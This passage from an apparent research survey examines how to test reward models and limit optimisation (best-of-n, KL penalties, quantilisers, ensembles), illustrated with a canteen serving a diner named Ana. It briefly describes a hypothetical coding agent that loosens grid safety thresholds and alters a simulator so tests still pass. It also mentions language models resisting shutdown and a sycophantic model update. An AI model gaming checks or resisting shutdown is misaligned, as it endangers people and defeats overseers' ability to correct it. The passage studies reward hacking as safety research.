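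*Whether or Where?* proposes checking whether the highest-scoring answers are correct more often than the policy's answers in general. The paper applies this check to 13 learned reward models on five tasks where a program can verify the answers. For each question, the researchers looked at the four highest-scoring answers out of 32. These were correct more often than average in 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task. The six exceptions were all in writing code. With one reward model, Starling-7B, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs lowered the share of correct ones by 16.5 percentage points compared with choosing at random.

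The researchers used half of the questions to choose a limit on n and the other half to check whether it helped. In the six bad combinations, the limit gained 9.2 points over best-of-32. Some models pass this test and others fail, and the results show which budgets are risky. But the test predicted where a limit would help barely better than ordinary ranking accuracy did (AUC 0.98 against 0.97). In these data, reward models that made errors among their highest-scored answers generally ranked poorly overall too.

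The top answers also have to be labelled for this check. Code with automatic tests is easy to label, but people have to label essays or advice, and their mistakes may be most common on the outputs that a reward model trained on their judgments scores highest.

### Benchmarks checked against training results

Running an existing benchmark takes little compute, and its designers can test whether its scores predict the results of training. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, which introduces the benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations. They had nine popular reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, they paired the winning responses with lower-scoring ones and trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B on the pairs using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a policy to comparisons without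 a reinforcement learning loop. They then put the nine trained policies on Chatbot Arena and collected 12,190 votes from users.

The best policy scored 1216 on the site's scale, and the untrained Llama scored 1178. On the usual reading of that scale, people would prefer the best policy's answers about 55% of the time. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the untrained Llama, though within the margin of error. One of those four was trained with Nemotron-4-340B, by far the largest reward model in the group.

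Of the measures that Frick and colleagues tried, accuracy on human votes predicted these results best, which gives the instrumentalist some support. The correlation was 0.77 for a reward model's average accuracy and 0.80 for its accuracy in weaker categories, such as maths or hard prompts. Frick and colleagues suggest that training can exploit a weakness in any category. Scores on the older RewardBench correlated negatively with the results. However, nine models is a small sample, and Frick and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to PPO, which may be more prone to overoptimisation than DPO.

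Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that how well a reward model's benchmark score predicted its performance under optimisation depended on the optimiser. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most with one good response and three bad ones. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 performance on seven other tests.

Malik and colleagues also trained policies with PPO against 17 of the reward models. Reward models with very low benchmark scores produced worse policies, but those scoring anywhere from about 50 to 68 led to similar results. Some of the top scorers hardly improved the policy, because they and the policy came from different starting models. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own starting model. They conclude that benchmark accuracy is necessary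 but not sufficient for good training.

Later benchmarks have not removed the difficulty. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences. Its ranking of models correlated at 0.26 with their ranking in best-of-n and at 0.37 with their ranking after PPO. Both correlations are low, though higher than those for the two benchmarks it was compared with. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasons before choosing. On one dataset, the accuracy of their choices correlated at 0.37 with the results of training, while a score that also checked their reasons correlated at 0.95. The comparison included the paper's own models, so it needs repeating on other people's reward models. But the result fits the criticism by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that a preference without its reasons is a poor guide to new options.

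A benchmark that correlates highly with policy quality can still lead a developer to choose a very bad reward model. Suppose 56 of 113 reward models lead to excellent policies and 57 lead to useless ones. The benchmark gives every good model a score of 1 and every bad model 0, except for one bad model that scores just above 1. The correlation between benchmark scores and policy quality is 0.98, but a developer who picks the top-scoring model gets a useless policy.

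Viola works out how much regret a reported correlation allows in the worst case. With K candidates, a correlation of r rules nothing out unless

1 − r² < 2.92/K.

For 113 candidates, a guarantee would require r to be about 0.987, so RewardBench 2's 0.87 is too low, as is a correlation of 0.80 over nine. This is a worst case, and Viola shows that regret is usually far smaller when an evaluator's errors are small and random. These benchmarks are therefore useful evidence for choosing a reward model, but the choice remains uncertain, and the developer still has to examine the resulting policy.

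### Fresh policies and deliberate searches

A reward model and a policy often develop together. People compare examples of the policy's behaviour, the reward model learns from the comparisons, and the policy trains on the updated reward model. If the final policy is good, that shows only that this series of changing reward models worked for training that one policy.

McKinney and colleagues freeze the final reward model and train a new policy on it from scratch. They tried this with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. When they gave the original policy more training between rounds of comparison, it ran better, but new policies trained on the frozen reward model ran worse. They suspect that most comparisons then came from competent running, so the reward model was trained on too little of the clumsy movement that a new policy starts with.

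Some reward functions do pass the test. In a simple two-room world that rewarded staying in one room, new policies trained on a single reward network often failed because the network gave high scores to places that were rare in its training data. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that new policies trained on its repaired reward functions did nearly as well as possible in simulations of traffic, blood glucose and a pandemic.

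In these experiments, the researchers knew the true reward. Outside a simulation, people could judge the new policy's behaviour instead, so the test meets the third condition. But Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) object in *STARC* that training a policy takes a lot of computation and that a bad result may come from the optimiser rather than the reward model. Even a perfectly accurate reward model can fail this test because the policy learns slowly from it, as Razin and colleagues showed.

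A tester can also search directly for outputs that score well and have people judge them. Cieślak and Łubiński describe a search in the engine-design task that was free to leave the normal range of designs. The checker rated the resulting designs 99.99% likely to be feasible, but only 1.8% of them were.

Such a discovery matters only if the optimiser could make it too. The search of Starling's scores described earlier found a text so improbable that best-of-n would never return it. A model should not fail the test because of an option that no optimiser can reach, so the search has to cover the options that the optimiser will have.

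Finding no failures is weaker evidence than finding one. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) simulates a scoring rule that overrates certain rare, bad options. With enough overrating, true value rises and then falls as n, the number of options sampled, increases. A tester who stopped before the peak would see only improvement.

### Distances that bound regret

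A suitable measure of distance between the score and the true value would let a developer bound regret without training anything. Skalse and colleagues explain that the ordinary numerical difference is unsuitable because rescaling every score can make it large without changing the ranking. It can also be too small. If the true values are all tiny, a model that reverses their signs differs from them only slightly but ranks every policy backwards.

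Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed a better distance, called EPIC, in 2020. It ignores changes in scale and certain changes to the rewards, such as an added constant, that never affect which policy is better, then measures how strongly the remaining rewards are correlated. Skalse and colleagues introduced STARC, a family of distances that also accounts for how actions lead from one situation to the next. They prove that a STARC distance bounds worst-case regret from both above and below, and that EPIC provides neither bound under their definition of regret. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) describes a version that runs from 0, where two reward functions rank policies almost identically, to 1, where they rank them in almost opposite order. Most pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart.

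For a single choice among equally weighted options, EPIC and this version of STARC both reduce to

distance = √((1 − r)/2),

where r is the correlation between score and true value. In the earlier example of 1,000 options, where the model scores only the worst one wrongly, the correlation is 0.994 and the distance is about 0.055. That looks small, but the optimiser picks the worst option.

The theorem allows this because it limits regret to the distance times a constant that depends on the environment. In this example, the constant has to be at least 18. A developer can't tell whether a distance is small enough without knowing the constant.

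More importantly, both distances require the true reward function, so they fail the third condition. Researchers can use them to compare reward-learning methods in simulations whose true reward they wrote themselves, but not to certify a model of what people want.

### Changing one feature and keeping the rest

All these tests can leave it unclear which feature of an output earns its score. If confident answers in the data are usually correct, a model that rewards confidence and a model that rewards correctness will agree on most pairs. A tester can tell the two models apart by intervening, for example by rewriting an answer in a more confident tone without changing its content. The tester then measures how much the score rises and whether people who have checked the facts prefer the new version.

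*Whether or Where?* reports an experiment of this kind. The researchers used the same 256 answers to each of 500 maths problems and varied only the reward model's input. One model from the Skywork series ranked right answers above wrong ones 81% of the time when given the question and the answer, and 80% when given only the answer. The model therefore relied little on the question itself, though this isn't necessarily a fault, since the working in an answer can reveal the question.

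For another reward model, Tulu, hiding the question in a way that also changed the conversation's layout lowered accuracy from 74% to 58%, and best-of-n began to do worse beyond n = 4. When the researchers masked the question but kept the usual layout, accuracy was 70% and they found no clear decline at larger n. The altered layout may have caused much of the failure, so the first test alone doesn't show that the model needs the question.

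Intervention tests can reject models that predict well, without requiring the true value of every option. But someone must decide which features ought to matter, and that is a normative assumption of the sort Armstrong and Mindermann describe. The worst limitation is that people only test features they think of. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update, and an optimiser may find a feature that nobody has identified.

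### Certifying a model up to a budget

These tests are most useful when combined to certify a model for one use. The developer first names the optimiser, its budget, its options and the judge, and sets the lowest acceptable result before seeing any results. In the canteen, this might mean best-of-n with n up to 100, on recipes from the current generator, with Ana judging each dish the morning after she has eaten it and read what was in it.

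The analyst runs the cheap tests first, measuring the model's accuracy on held-out choices and on stored failures, changing suspicious features one at a time, and searching the available recipes for ones that score highly but make bad dishes. If the model does badly, the analyst can repair it before anyone spends money on optimisation.

A model that passes still has to guide the optimiser. The kitchen runs best-of-n at several budgets, say 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100, and Ana judges the winners. Testing only at 100 could miss a drop in quality at smaller budgets. Under reinforcement learning, the equivalent is to judge outputs from several points in training alongside outputs from the base policy.

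Ana has to judge only the winners. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of them are unacceptable, she would have to eat 299 without finding an unacceptable one. At n = 100, the generator would have to write 29,900 recipes to produce those winners. At one dinner per weekday, the test would take more than a year, so the canteen may have to accept a weaker statistical guarantee or find more judges.

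The judgments must also be new. If the kitchen tries several versions of the model and reports the best one's score on the same dinners it used to choose that version, luck inflates the score. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports simulations in which this effect added 1.5 percentage points when choosing among 3 versions and 4.0 when choosing among 50. Estimates from separate data were within 0.4 points of the true score.

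A test with too few trials can produce a perfect result but only a weak guarantee. In one published evaluation of robots, an automatic scoring system appeared to pick the best policy for every task. Viola calculates that, with only about fifty trials behind each figure, the data guarantee only that the chosen policies' success rates are within 30 percentage points of the best available. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 5 points would take about a thousand trials per figure.

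The certificate no longer holds if the canteen changes the generator, the model, the diners or the judge. It can also stop holding when the canteen changes nothing, if diners adapt to the optimised menus as Lucas described, so somebody has to repeat the judgments after deployment.

### Optimisers stronger than those tried

A developer with a certificate for n = 100 may want to use n = 10,000. *Whether or Where?* proves that no finite set of outputs can rule out a decline beyond its own size. Suppose two reward models lead to the same results except in the top-scoring 1 in 10,000 of the policy's outputs. If true value runs from 0 to 1, the average results of best-of-n under the two models differ by at most

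1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n.

At n = 32 this is 0.003, which is too small for any practical test to detect. At n = 10,000 it is 0.63, so one model could be a good target and the other a bad one.

Testing many optimisers doesn't remove the problem. Viola considers an evaluator tested on a set of policies and then used to choose among those policies and a new one. With fewer than 19 tested policies, a 95% bound on regret must sometimes be uninformative, even if the new policy is like a random draw from the same source. Few robot evaluations include more than eight policies. A policy from a stronger optimiser also isn't like a random draw, because the developer wants it for finding options that the others missed.

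Extending a certificate to a stronger optimiser therefore requires an assumption about the untested options, for example that the model's largest errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. Such assumptions sometimes hold. In the 2022 experiments on overoptimisation, a formula chosen from results up to n = 1,000 still fit at n = 60,000. But those experiments used the same kind of optimiser on the same policy at both values, and the larger n raised the divergence only from about 6 nats to 10.

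*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* recommends training new policies for the same number of steps as in the repair, even though training for longer improved the policy further in its pandemic simulation. A developer who wants to optimise further can extend the certificate only by running the stronger optimiser and having the named judge assess what it produces before anyone relies on it.

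## How far limits on optimisation rescue the defence

An instrumentalist who accepts these objections can still make the weaker claim that a preference model is a valid target as long as the optimiser stays where the model is reliable. Testing can show that a model is reliable up to an optimisation budget that someone has tried, but the weaker claim also relies on the limit to prevent bad results that nobody has tested for.

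### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a limit of this kind in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantiliser sorts the base policy's actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1%, the canteen's generator could write 10,000 recipes, and the kitchen would cook one chosen at random from the 100 with the highest scores.

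A quantiliser only discards low-scoring actions and rescales the probabilities of the rest, so it never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy. Its expected harm is therefore at most 10 times the base policy's when q is 10%, and 100 times when q is 1%, as MIRI's announcement *New paper* (2015) explains. If one in a million of the generator's recipes would poison Ana, the chance that a 1% quantiliser poisons her is at most one in 10,000 per dinner, even if the model gives the poisonous recipes the highest scores.

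Best-of-100 has the same cap of 100, but it sometimes returns a recipe from below the top 1%. Taylor proved that no policy under a given cap has a higher expected score than the quantiliser. If scores follow a standard normal distribution, recipes from the 1% quantiliser average 2.67, and those from best-of-100 average 2.51.

This safety guarantee depends on how rarely the base policy causes disasters, not on how accurate the model is. It would hold even if the model scored recipes at random, though the dinners would then be no better. The till's record of Ana's choices isn't evidence of how often the base policy causes disasters. *Embedded Agency* raises the same difficulty by asking where trusted distributions come from and how anyone would estimate their expected error.

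The cap also does not protect against common faults. If 5% of the generator's recipes have almost no fibre, a 1% quantiliser may pick one of them every evening.

*When to use quantilization* examines another assumption, that effects missing from the score can only be harmful. Under that assumption, and with a limit on the base policy's average hidden harm, quantilising gives the best guarantee available. But suppose half of the generator's recipes have a hidden benefit of 10 and half have a hidden harm of 10. The average hidden effect is zero, yet a quantiliser might select only harmful recipes. When hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only imitating the base policy gives any guarantee. The post puts general autonomous tasks in this category and leaves open whether quantilisers suit important real tasks.

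Risk can also accumulate over repeated decisions, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games. Suppose a disaster requires three steps in a row, and the base policy takes each with a probability of 1%, so its risk of disaster is one in a million. A quantiliser that picks from the top 1% of actions at every step could take all three with certainty. If it picked from the top 1% of complete three-step plans instead, the risk would be at most one in 10,000, but it would have to search many more options.

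Taylor also considered whether a limited optimiser might build an unlimited one. A system that aims only for a good enough result could do this, since maximising is an effective way to get one. A quantiliser rarely would, provided the base policy rarely does. *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantiliser has no special reason to keep quantilising when it modifies itself or builds new agents. If such delegation is rare under the base policy, the cap still makes it unlikely on any one decision, but this gives little assurance for a system that makes millions of decisions.

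### KL penalties and early stopping

Developers more often use a KL penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents this as the typical protection against a policy that exploits errors in the reward model. Early stopping has a similar effect because it ends training before the policy has moved far.

A KL limit is weaker than a quantiliser's cap because it constrains an average over all outputs. A 1% quantiliser has a divergence of at most log 100, or 4.6 nats. But another policy with a divergence of 4.6 nats could cause the one-in-a-million disaster 38% of the time, by using all of that divergence to make the disaster more likely. Whether an optimiser would do so depends on how much the model overrates the disaster. Kwa and colleagues showed that when errors are heavy-tailed, a KL penalty may also fail to preserve any gain in true value.

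Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive an exact formula for what happens under the optimal policy with penalty λ. For a given prompt,

gain in true value = covariance of true value and w,

where w is exp(score/λ) divided by its average, and both the average and the covariance are over the base policy's outputs. As λ shrinks, a few high-scoring outputs get nearly all the weight. The shortfall compared with optimising true value can then grow exponentially with the size of the score's errors divided by λ.

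The formula also supports the instrumentalist when optimisation is weak. If λ is large, w is close to 1 + (score − average score)/λ, so the gain in true value is approximately the covariance of score and true value, divided by λ. A slight push towards higher scores therefore raises true value whenever score and true value are positively correlated across the base policy's outputs. A held-out test on those outputs can establish this correlation if the people judging them apply the right standard, so a good predictive record can justify weak optimisation.

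The effect of a given λ depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying all of Ana's utilities by ten doesn't change the model's accuracy, but it has the same effect on the optimised policy as cutting λ to a tenth. A developer who sets λ therefore needs to know whether the model is overconfident, as well as how often it ranks pairs correctly.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also use the formula to predict the results of optimisation before any training. In their experiments on summarisation and safety, estimates of the gain in score typically stabilised with fewer than a thousand outputs per prompt, though they needed more when the penalty was weak. Developers could estimate the gain in true value the same way if people judged the samples. But a thousand samples would almost certainly miss the one-in-a-million bad recipe that dominates when the KL penalty is weak, so the estimate would show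 no harm.

The score reached within a given KL budget also depends on the optimiser. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-n came close to the highest score achievable at each KL divergence, while PPO and two other training methods fell well short. A budget that is safe for one method may therefore be unsafe for another.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control, which keeps the trained policy close to the base policy, a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a faulty score without correcting the score. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative training on a fixed dataset can even lead to more exploitation of the reward model when training continues on the policy's new outputs.

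### Ensembles and cautious scores

Developers can also make the score itself more conservative. In 2023 Thomas Coste and colleagues reported that ensembles, which combine several reward models, reduce overoptimisation. If the models make different mistakes, a bad output scores well only when several of them overrate it at once.

Suppose three models of Ana all give a curry a score of 1, but give a stew 4, 3 and −1. Averaging favours the stew, at 2, and a rule that takes the lowest score favours the curry. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that one formula covers both rules:

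cautious score = −β × log(average of exp(−score/β)).

A large β gives the ordinary average, and a β close to zero gives the lowest score. At β = 10 the stew scores 1.76 and still wins, while at β = 1 it scores 0.07 and loses. A third common rule, which subtracts a penalty for disagreement, approximates the same formula.

All of these rules fail when the models share a mistake. Three models fitted to the till record will all leave out fibre, so their scores will agree even for a stew that has none. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that scores alone cannot reveal a shared error of this kind. If the stew were worse by some amount and every model overrated it by that much more, the scores would be the same, so detecting the error requires outside evidence about the stew.

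They also measure how much shared error reduces the value of extra models. If J models have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the error variance as much as averaging this many independent models would:

effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ).

In one test, four models were worth only about 1.5 independent ones. This implies a correlation of about 0.56 between the models, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of them would be worth only 1.8 independent models.

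That can still be useful. For errors with light tails, Afrin and Shihab bound the regret of best-of-n by a multiple of √(v log n), where v measures the variance of the combined error. If four models reduce v as much as 1.5 independent ones would, the kitchen can search 1,000 recipes with the same regret bound as 100 recipes with one model. Adding models that make the same errors as the first gives no such benefit.

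Using several reward models brought small gains in an experiment on school maths problems. A weak language model wrote 32 answers to each question, and an ensemble of five reward models chose one. The chosen answer was right for 10% of questions, although 37% had at least one right answer among the 32. Using five reward models instead of one raised the share of right answers by about 3 percentage points on average. No more sophisticated rule for combining the models' scores did detectably better than averaging them, but the experiment could easily have missed modest differences between rules because it had only 120 test questions and the language model solved only 3% of problems.

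Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as the number of models grows, the optimised policy approaches the one that would result from optimising the models' shared average. That policy is as good as one trained on true value under the same penalty if the models' errors cancel out, but it keeps any bias the models share.

Caution works best when errors come from too little data, as in Zhu and colleagues' four-option case. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) develops a cautious version of DPO that, unlike earlier ones, doesn't require knowing how the data were gathered. This method would not correct the model of Ana's choices, which would leave out fibre however many choices she made.

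### How much optimisation the data can support

If scarce data are the problem, developers should be able to optimise harder as they collect more comparisons. Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias work out how much harder in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, published in September 2026. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, they find that the achievable gain in true value grows roughly as

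√min(log M, K).

Whichever is smaller, log M or K, therefore limits the gain.

The theory assumes a large set of possible responses whose true values are drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a random fraction p of the responses is relevant. The base policy chooses without information about their true values, and the optimised policy can use the comparisons.

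The KL budget limits the gain because exceptional responses are rare. Choosing the best of e^K draws uses at most K nats, and for large K the chosen response has a value about σ√(2K) above average. No policy with a budget of K nats can gain more than σ√(2K).

The data set a separate limit on the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data give the policy no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gives an average result. The most the policy can do is pick the best of the 2pM relevant responses, which gains at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

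With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1%, the policy has information about at most 6,000 relevant responses, so the gain can't exceed 4.2σ. Ten times as many comparisons would raise this ceiling to only 4.7σ, so better data improve the target very slowly.

Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget of roughly log(pM). For best-of-n, whose divergence is about log n − 1, n should therefore grow in proportion to M. In the example, the rule gives 8 nats, or about 8,000 drafts. But the growth rate is more useful than the exact number, because nobody knows the right value of p for a real dataset, and the theorem showing that such gains are achievable only covers budgets up to log(p√(2M)), which is 2 nats here, or about 20 drafts.

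The theorem doesn't show that exceeding the budget does harm. The proxy in its constructive half scores each response at its expected true value given the comparisons. Maximising that proxy more strongly never lowers true value on average, though the gain stops growing. With real reward models, true value can decline past a peak, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, because those models summarise their data imperfectly.

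Aouad and colleagues tested the growth rate with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Then they ran best-of-n with n up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached.

For the smallest proxies, a formula in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak and one in log M explained 99.0%, so the two were hard to distinguish. A formula in √M explained only 80%. The advantage of √(log M) was clearer for the larger proxies when labels were free of noise. The pattern also held when noise reversed about a third of the labels, and when an idealised KL-penalised policy replaced best-of-n.

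These results are good evidence that returns to data diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for the budget rule, because the researchers found each peak by looking at gold scores. A developer without a gold model would need people to judge outputs at several budgets. Aouad and colleagues list tests with human preferences and actual policy training as future work.

### The information a safe objective needs

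In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026), Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy ask how much a designer would have to communicate about true value before a very capable system could safely maximise a fixed objective. In their setup, the designer specifies a proxy for how good each outcome is. The AI system then learns how the world works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy score.

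One example is a coding agent that runs software for an electricity grid. Its proxy rewards few outages and good results on simulated tests. Most outages happen because the grid shuts itself down for protection when sensor readings cross a threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass, and the grid is now at risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent that acted at random would be unlikely to get such changes accepted.

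They define a catastrophe as an average result below some threshold. The threshold lies between what a policy that knows nothing would achieve and the much worse result of competently pursuing an arbitrary objective. They then prove that avoiding catastrophe requires the proxy to contain at least this much information about true value:

(1 / attainability) × (information needed to identify a safe outcome).

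The second factor is large when safe outcomes are rare. Attainability is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the easiest outcome to achieve. It matters because the designer specifies the proxy before knowing which outcomes will be possible. If each safe outcome is probably out of reach, the proxy has to identify many of them.

Suppose the best possible value is 1, anything below 0.5 is a catastrophe, and pursuing an arbitrary objective yields a value of about one millionth. The second factor is then about 9 bits. If no outcome has more than a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable, the proxy needs at least 9 billion bits. Each labelled comparison provides at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 9 billion comparisons, or 30,000 times as many as in Aouad and colleagues' largest dataset.

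But the theorem assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent, so you can't learn anything about one outcome's value from another's. Preference models are useful because that assumption is false. For example, Ana's choices among existing curries are evidence of how much she would like a curry nobody has cooked yet.

Marklund and colleagues partly address this with a second theorem. They divide outcomes into groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same value, and the values of different groups are independent. The bound then depends on the chance that a whole group is attainable. They argue that this chance may be as small as the chance for a single outcome, but they assume that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. If a group instead contains a billion outcomes, and each independently has a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable,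 there is a 63% chance that at least one is attainable. The bound then falls from 9 billion bits to about 14.

Neither extreme is realistic, so the size of the bound for a real system is very uncertain. The argument is most convincing for systems that can reach situations unlike any in the preference data, where the model has little basis for generalising.

Marklund and colleagues also prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer can communicate, some proxy improves on the best uninformed policy if optimisation is weak enough. The only condition is that some of the equally promising starting policies might turn out better than others. For instance, an imperfect hint that one of two policies is better could justify choosing that policy slightly more often.

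This is encouraging for the fallback, but it only shows that a suitable proxy and level of optimisation exist. It leaves open whether a particular fitted preference model is such a proxy, how strongly anyone can safely optimise it, and how large the improvement would be.

### Changing the target along the way

Both of those results concern an objective that stays fixed during optimisation. Neth considers changing the proxy in stages, using a method from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. At each stage, the designer works out how much true value each attribute would add per unit of cost. The next proxy covers only the attributes that would add the most and the least, and the optimiser holds everything else fixed.

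In their recommender system example, the squares of revenue, engagement, diversity and well-being can add up to at most 100. If the levels start at 8, 4, 4 and 2, their total value is 18. A small increase in well-being uses the least of the 100 and a small increase in revenue uses the most, so the optimiser lowers revenue and raises well-being until both are about 5.8, which brings the total to 19.7. Trading revenue against engagement and then well-being against diversity in the same way brings all four to 5, the best possible state.

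As Neth points out, people use proxies because they can't measure everything that matters, but this method requires them to measure every attribute and its effect on true value. The kitchen would have to know that fibre mattered before it could switch to a proxy that included it.

Neth's less demanding proposal, "chill optimization", is to optimise a proxy until things start getting worse, then stop and look for a better proxy. This only requires knowing whether true value is rising or falling. It doesn't guarantee the best result, or even an improvement, since the first step might already do harm.

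In Neth's example of happiness and beauty, true value rises from 6 to a peak of 6.58 before it falls. Someone who stops on noticing the first decline keeps most of the gain, but if they notice only after true value has fallen by 1, they stop at 5.58, which is below where they started.

Decline can also be hard to notice because its effects may be delayed or could be explained by something else. If Ana feels tired after six months of optimised dinners, the cause may be the food or poor sleep. User reactions can also mislead, as they did before OpenAI released its sycophantic update. Even when people notice a decline, they can stop only if the AI system lets them. Neth cites some evidence of current language models resisting shutdown, though it is unclear how much of that is role-play.

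Marklund and colleagues suggest that a system could keep learning people's preferences while it acts. The designer could give feedback on its actions, and the system could ask about outcomes it is unsure of or learn from what it observes.

The designer could supply much less information if the system first found out which outcomes are attainable and then asked about those. In the simplest model, a proxy fixed in advance has to cover a huge number of possible situations. Asking only about attainable outcomes means the designer no longer needs to describe safe alternatives for all the other situations. In the numerical example, the requirement could fall from billions of bits to about 9.

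This works only if the system asks about the right outcomes before it acts and people understand what they are judging. Marklund and colleagues leave it to future research to establish when continual updating prevents catastrophe. Better questions will not help if Ana's answers leave out what matters to her health. The dinners she has been getting may also change her answers, and repeated refitting can settle on the worst menu, as with the canteen that kept adjusting its spiciness.

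### The cost of holding back

Every limit on optimisation also excludes some good results. If a model of Ana were perfect and true values followed a standard normal distribution, the best of a million recipes would be worth about 4.9 on average. A 1% quantiliser would average only 2.7. It also limits the chance of a rare success as much as the chance of a rare disaster. If the base policy has a one-in-a-trillion chance of writing a valuable new drug formula, a 1% quantiliser raises that to at most one in ten billion. Yet people want very capable AI systems partly to find solutions nobody would otherwise have thought of.

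Developers therefore have a reason to relax the limits. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites an argument that large departures from the initial model are acceptable when they improve reasoning. Allowing them may be sensible when a program can check the answers, but is harder to justify when the reward comes from a model of what people like.

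*Embedded Agency* describes a quantiliser's setting as a knob that seems to improve performance as someone turns it, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. Suppose the kitchen lowers q from 10% to 0.1%. If the model is accurate for ordinary recipes, the average dinner improves from about 1.8 to 3.4 standard deviations above the generator's average, but the upper limit on the risk of poisoning rises from one in 100,000 dinners to one in 1,000. Even if the actual risk is that high, the kitchen has a 78% chance of serving 250 dinners in a year without poisoning Ana. The cook would then have seen only better dinners, and might reasonably want to lower q again.
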